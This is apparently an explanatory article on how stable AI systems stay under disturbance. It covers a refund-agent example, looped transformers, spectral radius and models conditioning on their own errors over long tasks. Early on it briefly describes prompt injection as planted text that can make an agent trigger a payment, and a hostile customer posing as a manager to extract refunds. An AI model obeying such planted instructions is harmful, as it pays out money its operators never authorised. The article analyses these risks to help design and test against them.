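# Stability of AI architectures under attack, recursion and long deployment, and how to measure it

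## What it means for an AI system to stay stable

In engineering, a system such as a bridge, aircraft or power grid is stable when its behaviour stays within limits while something disturbs it. This definition is awkward to apply to AI systems built on language models, because much of what disturbs them is text, and they produce a good deal of that text themselves.

An online shop might put an AI system in charge of refunds. The system reads customers' messages, looks up orders, pays back up to $100 without approval and passes larger claims to a member of staff. It also writes a note on each case for later use. In a short trial it does all this well. Then a hostile customer sends forty messages in one evening, claiming to be a regional manager and rewording the demand after every refusal. Another customer's claim depends on "what we agreed last week", so the system consults its own note of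 that conversation, which is wrong. Finally, the shop runs the system for a month, over thousands of cases, while the file of notes grows. Good performance under one of these conditions is little evidence of good performance under the others. The hostile customer adapts each attempt to the last answer, the faulty note is an unintentional error, and over a month, errors too small to notice in a day accumulate.

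### The model and what surrounds it

The central component of the refund system is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the maximum amount of text the network can process in one pass. Text outside the window doesn't affect the next token unless a program copies it back in.

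A language model alone only produces text. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps. The program that runs it, called the scaffold, assembles the context, executes the model's commands and returns the results. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that a full agent also contains long-term memory, permissions for each tool, runtime safeguards, channels for human approval and audit logs. They explain that failures are more serious in an agent than in a chatbot, because a small error early in the trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in one run) can lead to harmful actions in later steps. They add that a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads and then follows as an instruction, can trigger a payment where a chatbot would only have written something misleading.

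"Architecture" therefore covers two things. Network architecture is the layout of the trained model itself. A transformer, the most common kind, relates each token directly to the others in the context; a state-space model compresses all earlier input into a hidden state of fixed size; a looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it answers. System architecture is everything around the model: memory, tools, permissions, the scaffold and any links to other agents. Two systems built on the same model can differ in stability, depending on where the shop sets its $100 limit. If the limit is in the written instructions, the model reads it in the same context window as the hostile customer's forty messages, and the outcome depends on the network. If the payment tool rejects larger sums, no message can change the limit.

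### A relation between four things

Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts from ecology and judged the general term "stability" too ambiguous to be useful. They replaced it with narrower properties, such as staying essentially unchanged or returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance. They also asked researchers to specify the variable, the disturbance and the time scale, among other things, whenever they make a claim about stability.

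Writers on AI seem to mean different things by stability. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks (2025) defines it as output that stays the same under specified perturbations of the input. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the word for both variance over repeated runs and resilience to minor perturbations. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) follows Lyapunov's classical theory of motion and requires that changes in a system's input-output relationship die away over time. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, distinguishes between keeping a profile of abilities, retaining taught material and correcting errors. A refund agent could meet any one of these definitions and fail the rest. For example, it might answer a reworded question identically today but quite differently in three weeks.

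It is better to define a system as stable if a given behaviour stays within a stated bound, under a stated disturbance, for a stated period. For the shop, the claim might be that payments above $100 without human approval occur in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, against customers who may send fifty messages each, for thirty days. The claim needs to include the disturbance and the period because otherwise a trial with only polite customers, or one lasting a single quiet afternoon, would be enough to confirm it.

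The ISO/IEC draft likewise tells developers to specify the perturbations at the start of a project and to set thresholds then or during design. But its definition of stability is too strict for agents. A refund agent should change its answer when the customer produces a receipt, but not when the customer merely repeats the demand. Elsewhere, the draft does accommodate such cases by allowing that a system may have to respond to a change within a set limit. The European Union's AI Act covers a narrower range of behaviours and disturbances. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), its treatment of systems that change after deployment deals almost exclusively with biased outputs that feed back into later decisions.

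A stability claim about an agent with memory also has to specify the agent's state at the start of the period. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an agentic system as "by design, an unstable test article", because accumulated state can make the same agent behave differently under identical conditions. For a tester, the refund agent with an empty notebook is therefore a different test article from the same agent with a month of notes.

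### Stable and wrong

Stability overlaps with several better-known properties. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, defines them, taking most of its definitions from an ISO/IEC specification. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Safety means not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

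Reliability is the concept closest to stability because it is also defined over a period and under given conditions, but it requires the system to do its job. Stability only requires the system's behaviour to stay within a bound, and that bound can enclose any behaviour, including bad behaviour. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns within thirty days of delivery, but the agent counts from the day of the order. It rejects many valid claims, but its decisions are stable because it rejects the same claims however the customer phrases them, on its first day in use and on its thirtieth.

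The opposite case is an agent with a good average and no constancy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks from one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time, and the shop runs every case five times. An agent with fixed weak spots gets 90% of the cases right in all five runs, while one that fails at random gets only 59% (0.9⁵) right every time. The shop could send the known weak spots to staff, but it can't do this with random failures because it can't predict them. The paper treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Its tests covered natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks, so a good score would not show that an agent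 can withstand the hostile customer.

A stable error is also hard to correct, because a correction acts on the system as another disturbance. If the agent returns to its old behaviour after every disturbance, it will also do so after the shop tries to correct it. The military testing paper therefore includes correction in its claims for system stability, requiring that authorised corrections be able to reach every part of the state that affects decisions, and in time. A usable stability claim has to name both the inputs that should not change the agent's behaviour and those that must.

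### The scalar example

A system with a memory follows a state update, a rule that turns the present state h and a new input x into the next state. The simplest useful case has a single number for its state:

h ← a·h + x

The factor a determines how much of the old state carries over. We can measure the effect of a disturbance by running the update twice with the same inputs but with starting states that differ by 1. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the inputs, and each step multiplies the remaining difference by a, so after n steps the difference is aⁿ.

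| a | Difference after 20 steps | Time to halve or double | Fixed point if x is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 10⁻¹² | halves in half a step | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | halves in 6.6 steps | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | halves in 69 steps | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | never changes | none |
| 1.05 | 2.65 | doubles in 14 steps | −20, but every departure from it grows |

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For the update a·h + x, the fixed point is h = x/(1 − a). When a lies between −1 and 1, the state converges to this point from any starting value. At a = 1, a steady input makes the state grow without limit, and a disturbance neither fades nor grows.

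Real systems have states of many numbers and nonlinear updates, so the condition on a needs a more general form, such as contraction. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) defines a recurrent network (one that carries a hidden state from each input to the next) as stable if, for some number λ below 1, any two states given the same input end the step at most λ times as far apart as they began. If the update is linear, a matrix replaces a, and its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, determines whether disturbances eventually vanish. For a nonlinear update, the spectral radius applies only to small disturbances near a fixed point.

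A disturbance can grow before it shrinks, even when the spectral radius is below 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5. A disturbance of (0, 1) grows to a size of about 10 after one step and is still about 7.5 after three, though it falls below 0.001 by the twentieth. A system that must stay within a bound of 5 would therefore fail at the first step. Contraction in Euclidean distance rules out this growth, so it is the stronger condition.

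These quantities appear in working designs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a simplified linear description, a looped model that receives its input only at the start has a spectral radius of exactly 1, the borderline case in the table. Parcae, a looped design that *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) starts from, keeps its learned carry-over factors between 0 and 1.

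Distance is the wrong measure for some failures. If an agent wrongly pays out $5,000, it hardly matters that its state later drifts back to normal. The hazard rate suits such cases better. It is the chance that the agent fails in the next step or hour, given that it hasn't failed so far. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) covers the simplest case, a constant hazard rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work then has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

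Whether real agents behave this way is in dispute, partly because the measured hazard rate can fall even when no individual run becomes safer. Suppose half of all runs carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and half carry 90%. In the first hour, half the runs fail. Nine in ten of the survivors come from the lower-risk half, so only 18% fail in the second hour. Ord has since concluded that agents' hazard rates do decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, and that repeated runs of the same task can help to test it, given some assumptions about how the runs and tasks relate.

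### Losing the disturbance and the information together

In the scalar example, the state is the latest input, plus a times the one before, plus a² times the one before that, and so on. An input from twenty steps back therefore has weight a²⁰, the same fraction that remains of a disturbance of that age. At a = 0.25, both the customer's lie and the order number are effectively gone, because the update shrinks all inputs at the same rate.

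Miller and Hardt prove more generally that in a contracting network, the effect of an input on the state falls below any chosen amount once the input is far enough in the past, so a network that reads only recent input makes nearly the same predictions. When they forced an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates, to be stable, its perplexity on a word-prediction test (lower is better) worsened from 95.7 to 113.2. A simpler recurrent network did no worse on that test when made stable, and neither type did worse at predicting music. They infer that where stable and unstable networks perform equally well, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unstable network doesn't have it. These were small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

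How much accuracy a network loses by being stable depends on how long information stays useful. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) studies forecasts in which the relevance of the past declines as a power of its age, far more slowly than the exponential aᵏ. A network that contracts by at least a factor ρ at every step can then forecast accurately only if ρ is close to 1. If relevance falls with the square of age, cutting the permitted error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the upper bound on the stability margin, −log ρ, about fivefold. Song also trained small models under a fixed contraction limit. A state-space model left 0.0007% of the variation unexplained when relevance faded at the same rate as the contraction, 1.1% when it followed a power law, and 4.5% when it faded exponentially but more slowly than the contraction.

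When inputs keep arriving, memory works better with some decay than with a = 1. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that with no decay, an endless stream of inputs ends in catastrophic forgetting, because old signals never fade and their interference with new ones keeps growing. With decay λ, the paper gives the clarity of an item K steps back as proportional to λᴷ√(1 − λ²). This peaks at λ = √(K/(K + 1)), so the best rate of forgetting depends on how far back the system will need to recall. The best λ is 0.91 for an item five steps old and 0.98 for one twenty steps old.

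One solution is to let *a* vary with the input, so that the update can keep the order number and drop the abuse. The LSTM's gates do this, as do the "selective" state-space models that Song names as possible exceptions to the theorem. But whoever writes the input then has some influence over what the system keeps. The same trade-off applies on a larger scale to the refund agent's notes. If its scaffold wipes them every night, a false note can do damage for at most a day, but the agent also loses its true notes.

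### Four senses of "recursive"

Stability under recursion is hard to discuss because "recursion" has at least four meanings, each with a different state, step and likely failure.

Recursion can also mean repeated layers. The looped transformer described in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) passes its hidden state through the same block repeatedly, adding the original input back before each pass. The scalar example shows why. When a is below 1, the state shrinks to zero if x enters only once, whereas adding x at every step gives a fixed point of x/(1 − a), which depends on x. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves a related result for real looped networks, that their fixed points cannot depend strongly on the input unless they keep receiving it.

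Recursion can also mean feeding a model's output back to it as input. Every language model does this token by token, and the refund agent also does it when it reads the note it wrote last week. Here the state is text, which people can inspect, but the model may treat its own mistake as a fact about the customer.

An agent that splits "settle this complaint" into "check the delivery" and "work out the refund", and hands each part to a copy of itself, builds a tree of nested goals. Its stability depends on whether an error in one branch stays there or returns to the parent as a finished result, and whether the limits on the parent's authority still apply to the copies.

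In self-modification, the system alters its own weights, its code or the rules for its memory. This changes the update itself, whereas the other three senses involve changes only to the state. A value of *a* measured last week may therefore not describe the system this week. The ISO/IEC draft addresses part of this problem separately by requiring developers of a network that keeps learning in service to assess the updated version on both the new data and the old.

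## Networks that run the same layers repeatedly

A standard transformer passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, so a deeper network is also a larger one. A looped model gets more depth from the same weights by running some layers several times. A few opening layers, called the prelude, turn the tokens into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers for each token. A shared group of layers then updates this state T times, using the same weights on every pass. The closing layers, called the coda, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The models in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* have one block before the loop, two inside it and one after it, so with five passes they do the computation of twelve blocks but store the weights of only four.

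Looping can improve a model without adding weights. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, on all twelve benchmarks, including by 14 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. With equal computation per answer, it came close to an ordinary model of 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading, although the larger model took 1.4 times less compute to train. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) found a smaller benefit in models of 46 to 110 million parameters. Running a six-layer network's layers twice gave only 24% of the improvement in next-token prediction that came from doubling the number of separate layers.

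The other attraction is that T can change after training. A builder could run four passes on a simple order lookup and forty on a complicated refund claim, without adding weights or lengthening the context. This works only if the coda can still use the state after forty passes, and often it can't. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and a nominal training depth of four passes. Ouro solved 75% of the GSM8K problems with four passes and 58% with eight, a decline researchers call overthinking.

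### What makes a loop settle

One pass of the loop is an update h ← f(h, x), where h is the hidden state and x is the encoded question. The Jacobian J of this update is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the new state per unit change in the j-th number of the old one, for small changes. A small disturbance δ to h therefore becomes roughly Jδ after one pass. Near a fixed point, J barely changes between passes, and its spectral radius ρ determines whether the disturbance eventually shrinks or grows, much as |a| does in the scalar example.

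Small disturbances die away if ρ is below 1 and grow in at least one direction if it is above 1. Labovich points out that rounding errors are enough to start this growth, so in practice the state almost never reaches a fixed point where ρ is above 1. If ρ is exactly 1, the state approaches the fixed point very slowly, and training gradients may explode.

If the question enters only at the start, a value below 1 makes the loop lose the question along with the disturbances, as in the scalar example. Labovich proves that the local influence of the original input shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. The possible end states don't depend on the question x, because they are fixed points, which solve f(h) = h, and this doesn't contain x. There is one equation for each number in the state, so for almost all weights the solutions are isolated points, and the question can only affect which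 one the state reaches.

Re-injecting the question on every pass changes the equation to f(h, x) = h, whose solution moves when x does. At a stable fixed point, the sensitivity of the settled state to the question is

(I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x,

where I is the identity matrix. In the scalar example this is 1/(1 − a), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. A loop that is only just stable can therefore settle reliably and still magnify a small change in the question.

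Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals along a string of bits). He trained the prefix-sum models on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Every model without re-injection scored zero on the longer strings. The best model with re-injection also beat the best one without it on the hard chess and sudoku problems.

Even with re-injection, the loop settles only within a narrow range of weights, partly because the residual connection adds the old state to the block's output. If the old state passes through unchanged, it contributes an identity matrix to the Jacobian, and the layers must cancel part of it in every direction without overshooting. Outer normalisation, which rescales the state at the end of each pass, widens the range of weights. With it, Labovich's best score rose by 13 points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. He treats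 his stability conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they don't establish how close to a fixed point the state has to start.

Larger models also seem to need more than re-injection. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) studies looped mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. With only re-injection added, performance degraded substantially as the number of loops increased. A recipe combining several mechanisms remained stable and was scaled to about 1.7 billion parameters.

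### Running past the trained depth

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* first measured, in four existing models, how far the state after each pass was from the state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted version of Llama all re-inject the input, and their states converged quickly. Ouro doesn't re-inject it, and its state kept drifting. When the state converges, each layer in the block reaches its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle on every pass.

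These models differ in many other ways, so the paper also reports a controlled experiment. In a version of Parcae with 140 million parameters, a single number ρ replaced the learned factors that carry the old state forward. The experiment varied ρ from 0.25 to 1.0. The number of passes varied randomly during training, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. The trained models then ran for up to 128 passes.

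At ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose beyond the trained depth. At ρ = 0.25, state size and perplexity held steady. How widely attention spreads over earlier tokens normally follows the same pattern in every pass. That pattern stayed close to its trained form at 0.25 and drifted at 1.0. The weights are identical on every pass, so the likely explanation is that the layers received states unlike any in training during late passes at 1.0.

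This is good evidence that stability prevents damage from extra passes, at least in a small model, but it doesn't show that extra passes help, because the stable model's perplexity only held steady. The ρ in this experiment is the spectral radius of the linear carry-over alone, which can differ greatly from that of the full Jacobian. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studied a small variant of Parcae and proved that when the carry-over factor is uniform, the full Jacobian's spectral radius is at least as large as that factor. In ten untrained networks with a factor of 0.3, the full radius averaged 0.84. One of them did not settle within 20,000 passes, although its state stayed bounded.

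Some models gain from extra passes, but the known gains are limited. *UpLoop* (2026) converted a pretrained model into a looped one and trained it with up to three loops. Adding a fourth loop raised its average benchmark score from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses a looped attention block that labels graphs, and finds that extra passes help only within a finite window. The block can label harder graphs than those it trained on, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the training graphs and the number of training passes.

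### Three ways to train for stability

The simplest remedy is to vary the number of passes during training, so that the coda learns to decode states from several depths. Kolokolov trained six-layer models on 2 billion tokens with different ranges of passes, then ran each model at several depths. The table gives the validation loss in nats, where lower is better. An ordinary six-layer model had a loss of 2.951.

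| Passes in training | 1 pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 | not measured |
| Random, 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
| Random, 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

Both random schedules almost eliminated the damage from extra passes. Each pass after the first has learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its contribution. When the training range included a single pass, the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5. A model that sometimes has to answer after one pass does most of the processing in that pass, so later passes change little. With a range of 2 to 4, the gates stayed between 0.6 and 0.9. Performance that stays flat as passes are added can therefore mean either that the loop is stable or that its later passes have little effect.

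Another remedy is to penalise a large spectral radius directly, as Yang and colleagues do in STARS. The full Jacobian of a language model is too large to compute, but software can calculate its effect on a single direction without constructing the matrix. STARS uses one such calculation to roughly estimate the spectral radius and adds the square of the estimate to the training loss. It also varies the number of passes at random.

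They first tried STARS on four-digit addition with a one-layer model. Random pass counts alone had helped similar models stay accurate for longer but hadn't stopped their states from drifting. With STARS, accuracy stayed at 100% at every depth tested, and the state converged to a fixed point. This is surprising given Labovich's argument, because the loop received the question only once. But his theorem allows this, because four-digit addition has a finite number of answers and a loop could have a separate fixed point for each.

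The harder test was to fine-tune Ouro on 400,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.52 | 67.41 | 55.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.25 | 70.46 | 52.97 |
| Fine-tuning with STARS | 66.90 | 74.18 | 65.55 |

On GSM8K, STARS raised peak accuracy by 4.01 points. It also reduced the drop in accuracy between the peak and eight passes from 20.47 points to 8.26, though accuracy was still lower at eight passes than at four. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the score at four passes but worsened it at eight, and testing only at the usual depth would not have revealed that decline.

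A fixed-point objective instead penalises how far the state moves on the last training pass. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models with a hidden width of 256 and 800 training examples per difficulty level. The models were trained with 16 passes and then run for up to 128.

To see whether a loop was settling, they measured its Lyapunov exponents. The largest exponent is the average rate at which a small difference δ between two runs grows:

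λ = (1/n) ln(|δₙ| / |δ₀|).

Near a fixed point, the exponent λ approaches ln ρ over many passes, where ρ is the spectral radius at that point. A negative λ therefore means the loop is settling. Unlike ρ, λ also applies to a loop that never reaches a fixed point. Viakhirev and colleagues classed a run as settling if its largest exponent was below −0.05, drifting if it was above 0.05, and marginal in between.

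On sudoku puzzles harder than those in training, accuracy rose from 0.19 at the trained depth to 0.34 at the best depth tested. Without the fixed-point objective, accuracy never exceeded 0.03, and the largest exponent went from −0.06 to +0.10, meaning that small differences grew by about 10% per pass instead of shrinking by about 6%. The score accepts any valid completion because many of the harder puzzles have several. Only 6.2% of answers matched the solution used to make the puzzle.

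On a task about finding which nodes of a graph are reachable, the model without the objective still peaked at 0.97 but lost up to 0.37 of its accuracy by 128 passes. On addition with long carries, adding the objective to a generic recurrent model raised accuracy on unseen, harder sums from 0.12 to 0.88 and removed the loss of accuracy at high pass counts. But with the objective added, one of the other architectures stopped fitting its training data in all ten runs.

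Viakhirev and colleagues also prove a condition under which extra passes can't change the answer, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the state has to move a distance of more than 2 before the readout gives a different answer. If the next step has length 0.1 and each later step is 0.9 times as long as the one before, the remaining steps add up to 1, so the answer can't change however long the loop runs. In their experiments, 164 runs learned their task well enough to test this. None of the 17 settling runs lost more than 0.004 of its accuracy with extra passes, while 30% of the marginal runs and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 0.1.

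### Settled states can be wrong, and useful ones may never settle

One of Viakhirev and colleagues' sudoku models lacked the connections that pass information along rows, columns and boxes. It settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles. A loop can also pass the right answer before it settles. Buehlmaier trained a model with a hidden width of 32 to copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to the end. Attention could reach back only one position per pass, so the symbol had to travel step by step. With eight passes, the number used in training, accuracy was 100%. It fell to 42% at ten passes and to chance at twelve, and remained at chance once the loop had settled.

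Training had made that settled state more stable, lowering its spectral radius from about 0.84 to 0.72, but the readout could no longer recover the symbol from it. After eight passes, when the model was answering correctly, the local spectral radius was 1.24 and 1.66 on the two inputs Buehlmaier examined, so small disturbances were still growing when the state was most useful. A model trained with a random number of passes from 7 to 16 remained accurate across that wider range but got worse outside it.

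Short-lived growth of this kind seems to be common in working loops. In Viakhirev and colleagues' successful models, the largest possible stretch in a single pass was four to five times the spectral radius. A penalty on the spectral radius still allows such growth, which may help if the computation depends on it.

Ouro is a larger example of a useful model that doesn't settle. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it averaged at least 55% on the maths benchmarks at every depth in their table. A retrofitted Llama model scored 15.8% with two passes, 18.8% with four and 19.6% with eight. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that model's family to be stable. The very different training of the two models may account for most of the gap, but choosing between them by convergence alone would still mean choosing the one that is much worse at maths.

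Overthinking doesn't require the state to grow uncontrollably, either. In one run, Kolokolov's model was trained with exactly two passes, and its loss rose from 2.92 at two passes to 4.06 at six. The state changed direction less with each pass, and its length grew by only about 9% per pass. The layers normalise the state before processing it, so only its direction affects what they compute. That direction was settling, but towards a state that the output layer hadn't been trained on.

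This makes it hard to decide when a loop should stop. A monitor that measured the whole change in the state of Kolokolov's model would never have shown that it had settled. One that measured only direction would have shown this by the fourth or fifth pass, while the predictions were getting worse. Kolokolov recommends monitoring the output instead, for example the change in next-token probabilities. That wouldn't be enough for Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. When Viakhirev and colleagues gave it carry problems, its accuracy fell from 0.69 at eight passes to zero at 32 and above, because it gave the same wrong token for every input, with perfectly steady output. Detecting this failure requires testing the model on problems with known answers at every depth that the system may use.

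The evidence on whether Huginn settles is also contradictory. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that it converged quickly, whereas Viakhirev and colleagues tracked 2,585 tokens and found that none did. The first paper measured distance to the state after 128 passes on maths problems, and the second measured how small differences grow across seven kinds of task. These different methods may explain part of the disagreement, because a state could come close to its later position while small differences within it neither grow nor shrink. Viakhirev and colleagues repaired some of the damage by training a small adapter to pull Huginn's later states back towards its state after eight passes. At 128 passes, accuracy at copying digits rose from zero to 100%, but the adapter didn't enable the model to solve harder problems with more passes.

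### The size of the models

Most of the direct causal evidence comes from small models. Labovich used a single layer, Viakhirev and colleagues used a width of 256, and the experiment that varied ρ used 140 million parameters. Some tests of remedies used larger models. For example, STARS was tested on Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) and the adapter on Huginn (3.5 billion). *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* trained models of 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the largest on 343.6 billion tokens. Kolokolov cites looped models with 4 billion or more parameters.

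It is unclear whether the stability results hold for much larger networks. Buehlmaier varied the width of untrained networks from 32 to 256 at a carry-over factor of 0.9. Each doubling of width reduced the gap between the spectral radius and 1 by about a third, and the share of networks that failed to settle rose from 17–20% to 29%. At a factor of 0.3, the gap did not shrink in this way. Training could change this pattern, as it did in the copying model, where the gap widened.

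None of these papers identifies a frontier system (one of the most capable models available) that uses looped layers. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies often keep the architecture of their commercial models secret.

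## Models that build on their own earlier output

A looped network finishes its passes before it produces a token. Every language model, looped or not, is also in a longer loop because it reads its own earlier output. Nothing in that text marks which parts are correct. If the refund agent writes "$84" where the order shows $48, every later calculation starts from $84.

### A constant chance of error

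Suppose a task takes t steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the probability of success is

P(t) = pᵗ.

The horizon H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is 693.

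| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore lengthens the horizon tenfold, but raises the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can for this reason make progress look slower than it is. Even a model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right can do only ten in a row with a 99% chance of success, as the last column shows.

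The formula assumes independent errors with the same probability at every step. Suppose instead that half of all runs are free of errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step. The average is still 1%, but 62% of runs now complete 69 steps without an error, compared with 50% under the formula. If the error rate rises during a run, fewer runs do.

The formula also leaves out self-correction. If a check catches and repairs 90% of errors, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 becomes an effective 0.999, and the number of steps rises from 69 to 693. The refund agent's check could be as simple as comparing each amount with the order record before paying.

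### When the context contains mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn supplies a word, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing out any working.

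This is the scalar example with a = 1, because the new total is the old total plus an input. An error in the total stays the same size. The experiment therefore used two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy is the share in which the latest update was right, even if it started from a wrong total.

The models were open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, while a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also declined during the runs.

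Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same in every version, so any differences in accuracy came from the content. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, which is an effect of self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

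Larger models handled longer tasks better but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This may be because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and another wrong total is likely after a long run of them.

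Thinking, in which a model writes out reasoning before each answer, did solve the problem in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Merely prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

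Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because until then the context contains no mistakes. Task accuracy counts a run as failed from its first mistake onwards, so Qwen3-32B's short horizon must have another cause. That cause may be the difficulty of keeping a running total. In tests of the separate parts of the task, models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly over long runs, but they slowly got worse at keeping a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, such as most of what the refund agent does, because it makes recovery less likely.

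The remedies that Sinha and colleagues tried have drawbacks. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy considerably, but this works because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. A refund agent that kept only recent turns might lose the order number. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers used up the context faster, and the thinking models often made mistakes while rechecking. A majority vote over several answers to each turn barely helped, which suggests that the samples often shared an error.

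A separate test put many words into a single turn and recorded the most words whose values a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, Claude's result corresponds to one error in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5's to one in about 9,800. The word counts are based on 20 to 50 runs per model. They may overstate how many sequential steps a model can manage, because a network could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel.

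Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household simulation. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

### More work or harder work

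The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used one of them, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, but tested separately the abilities that a long task requires. At each of 400 steps, the model received a record and had to number it, copy its code, add two integers and report whether the code had appeared before.

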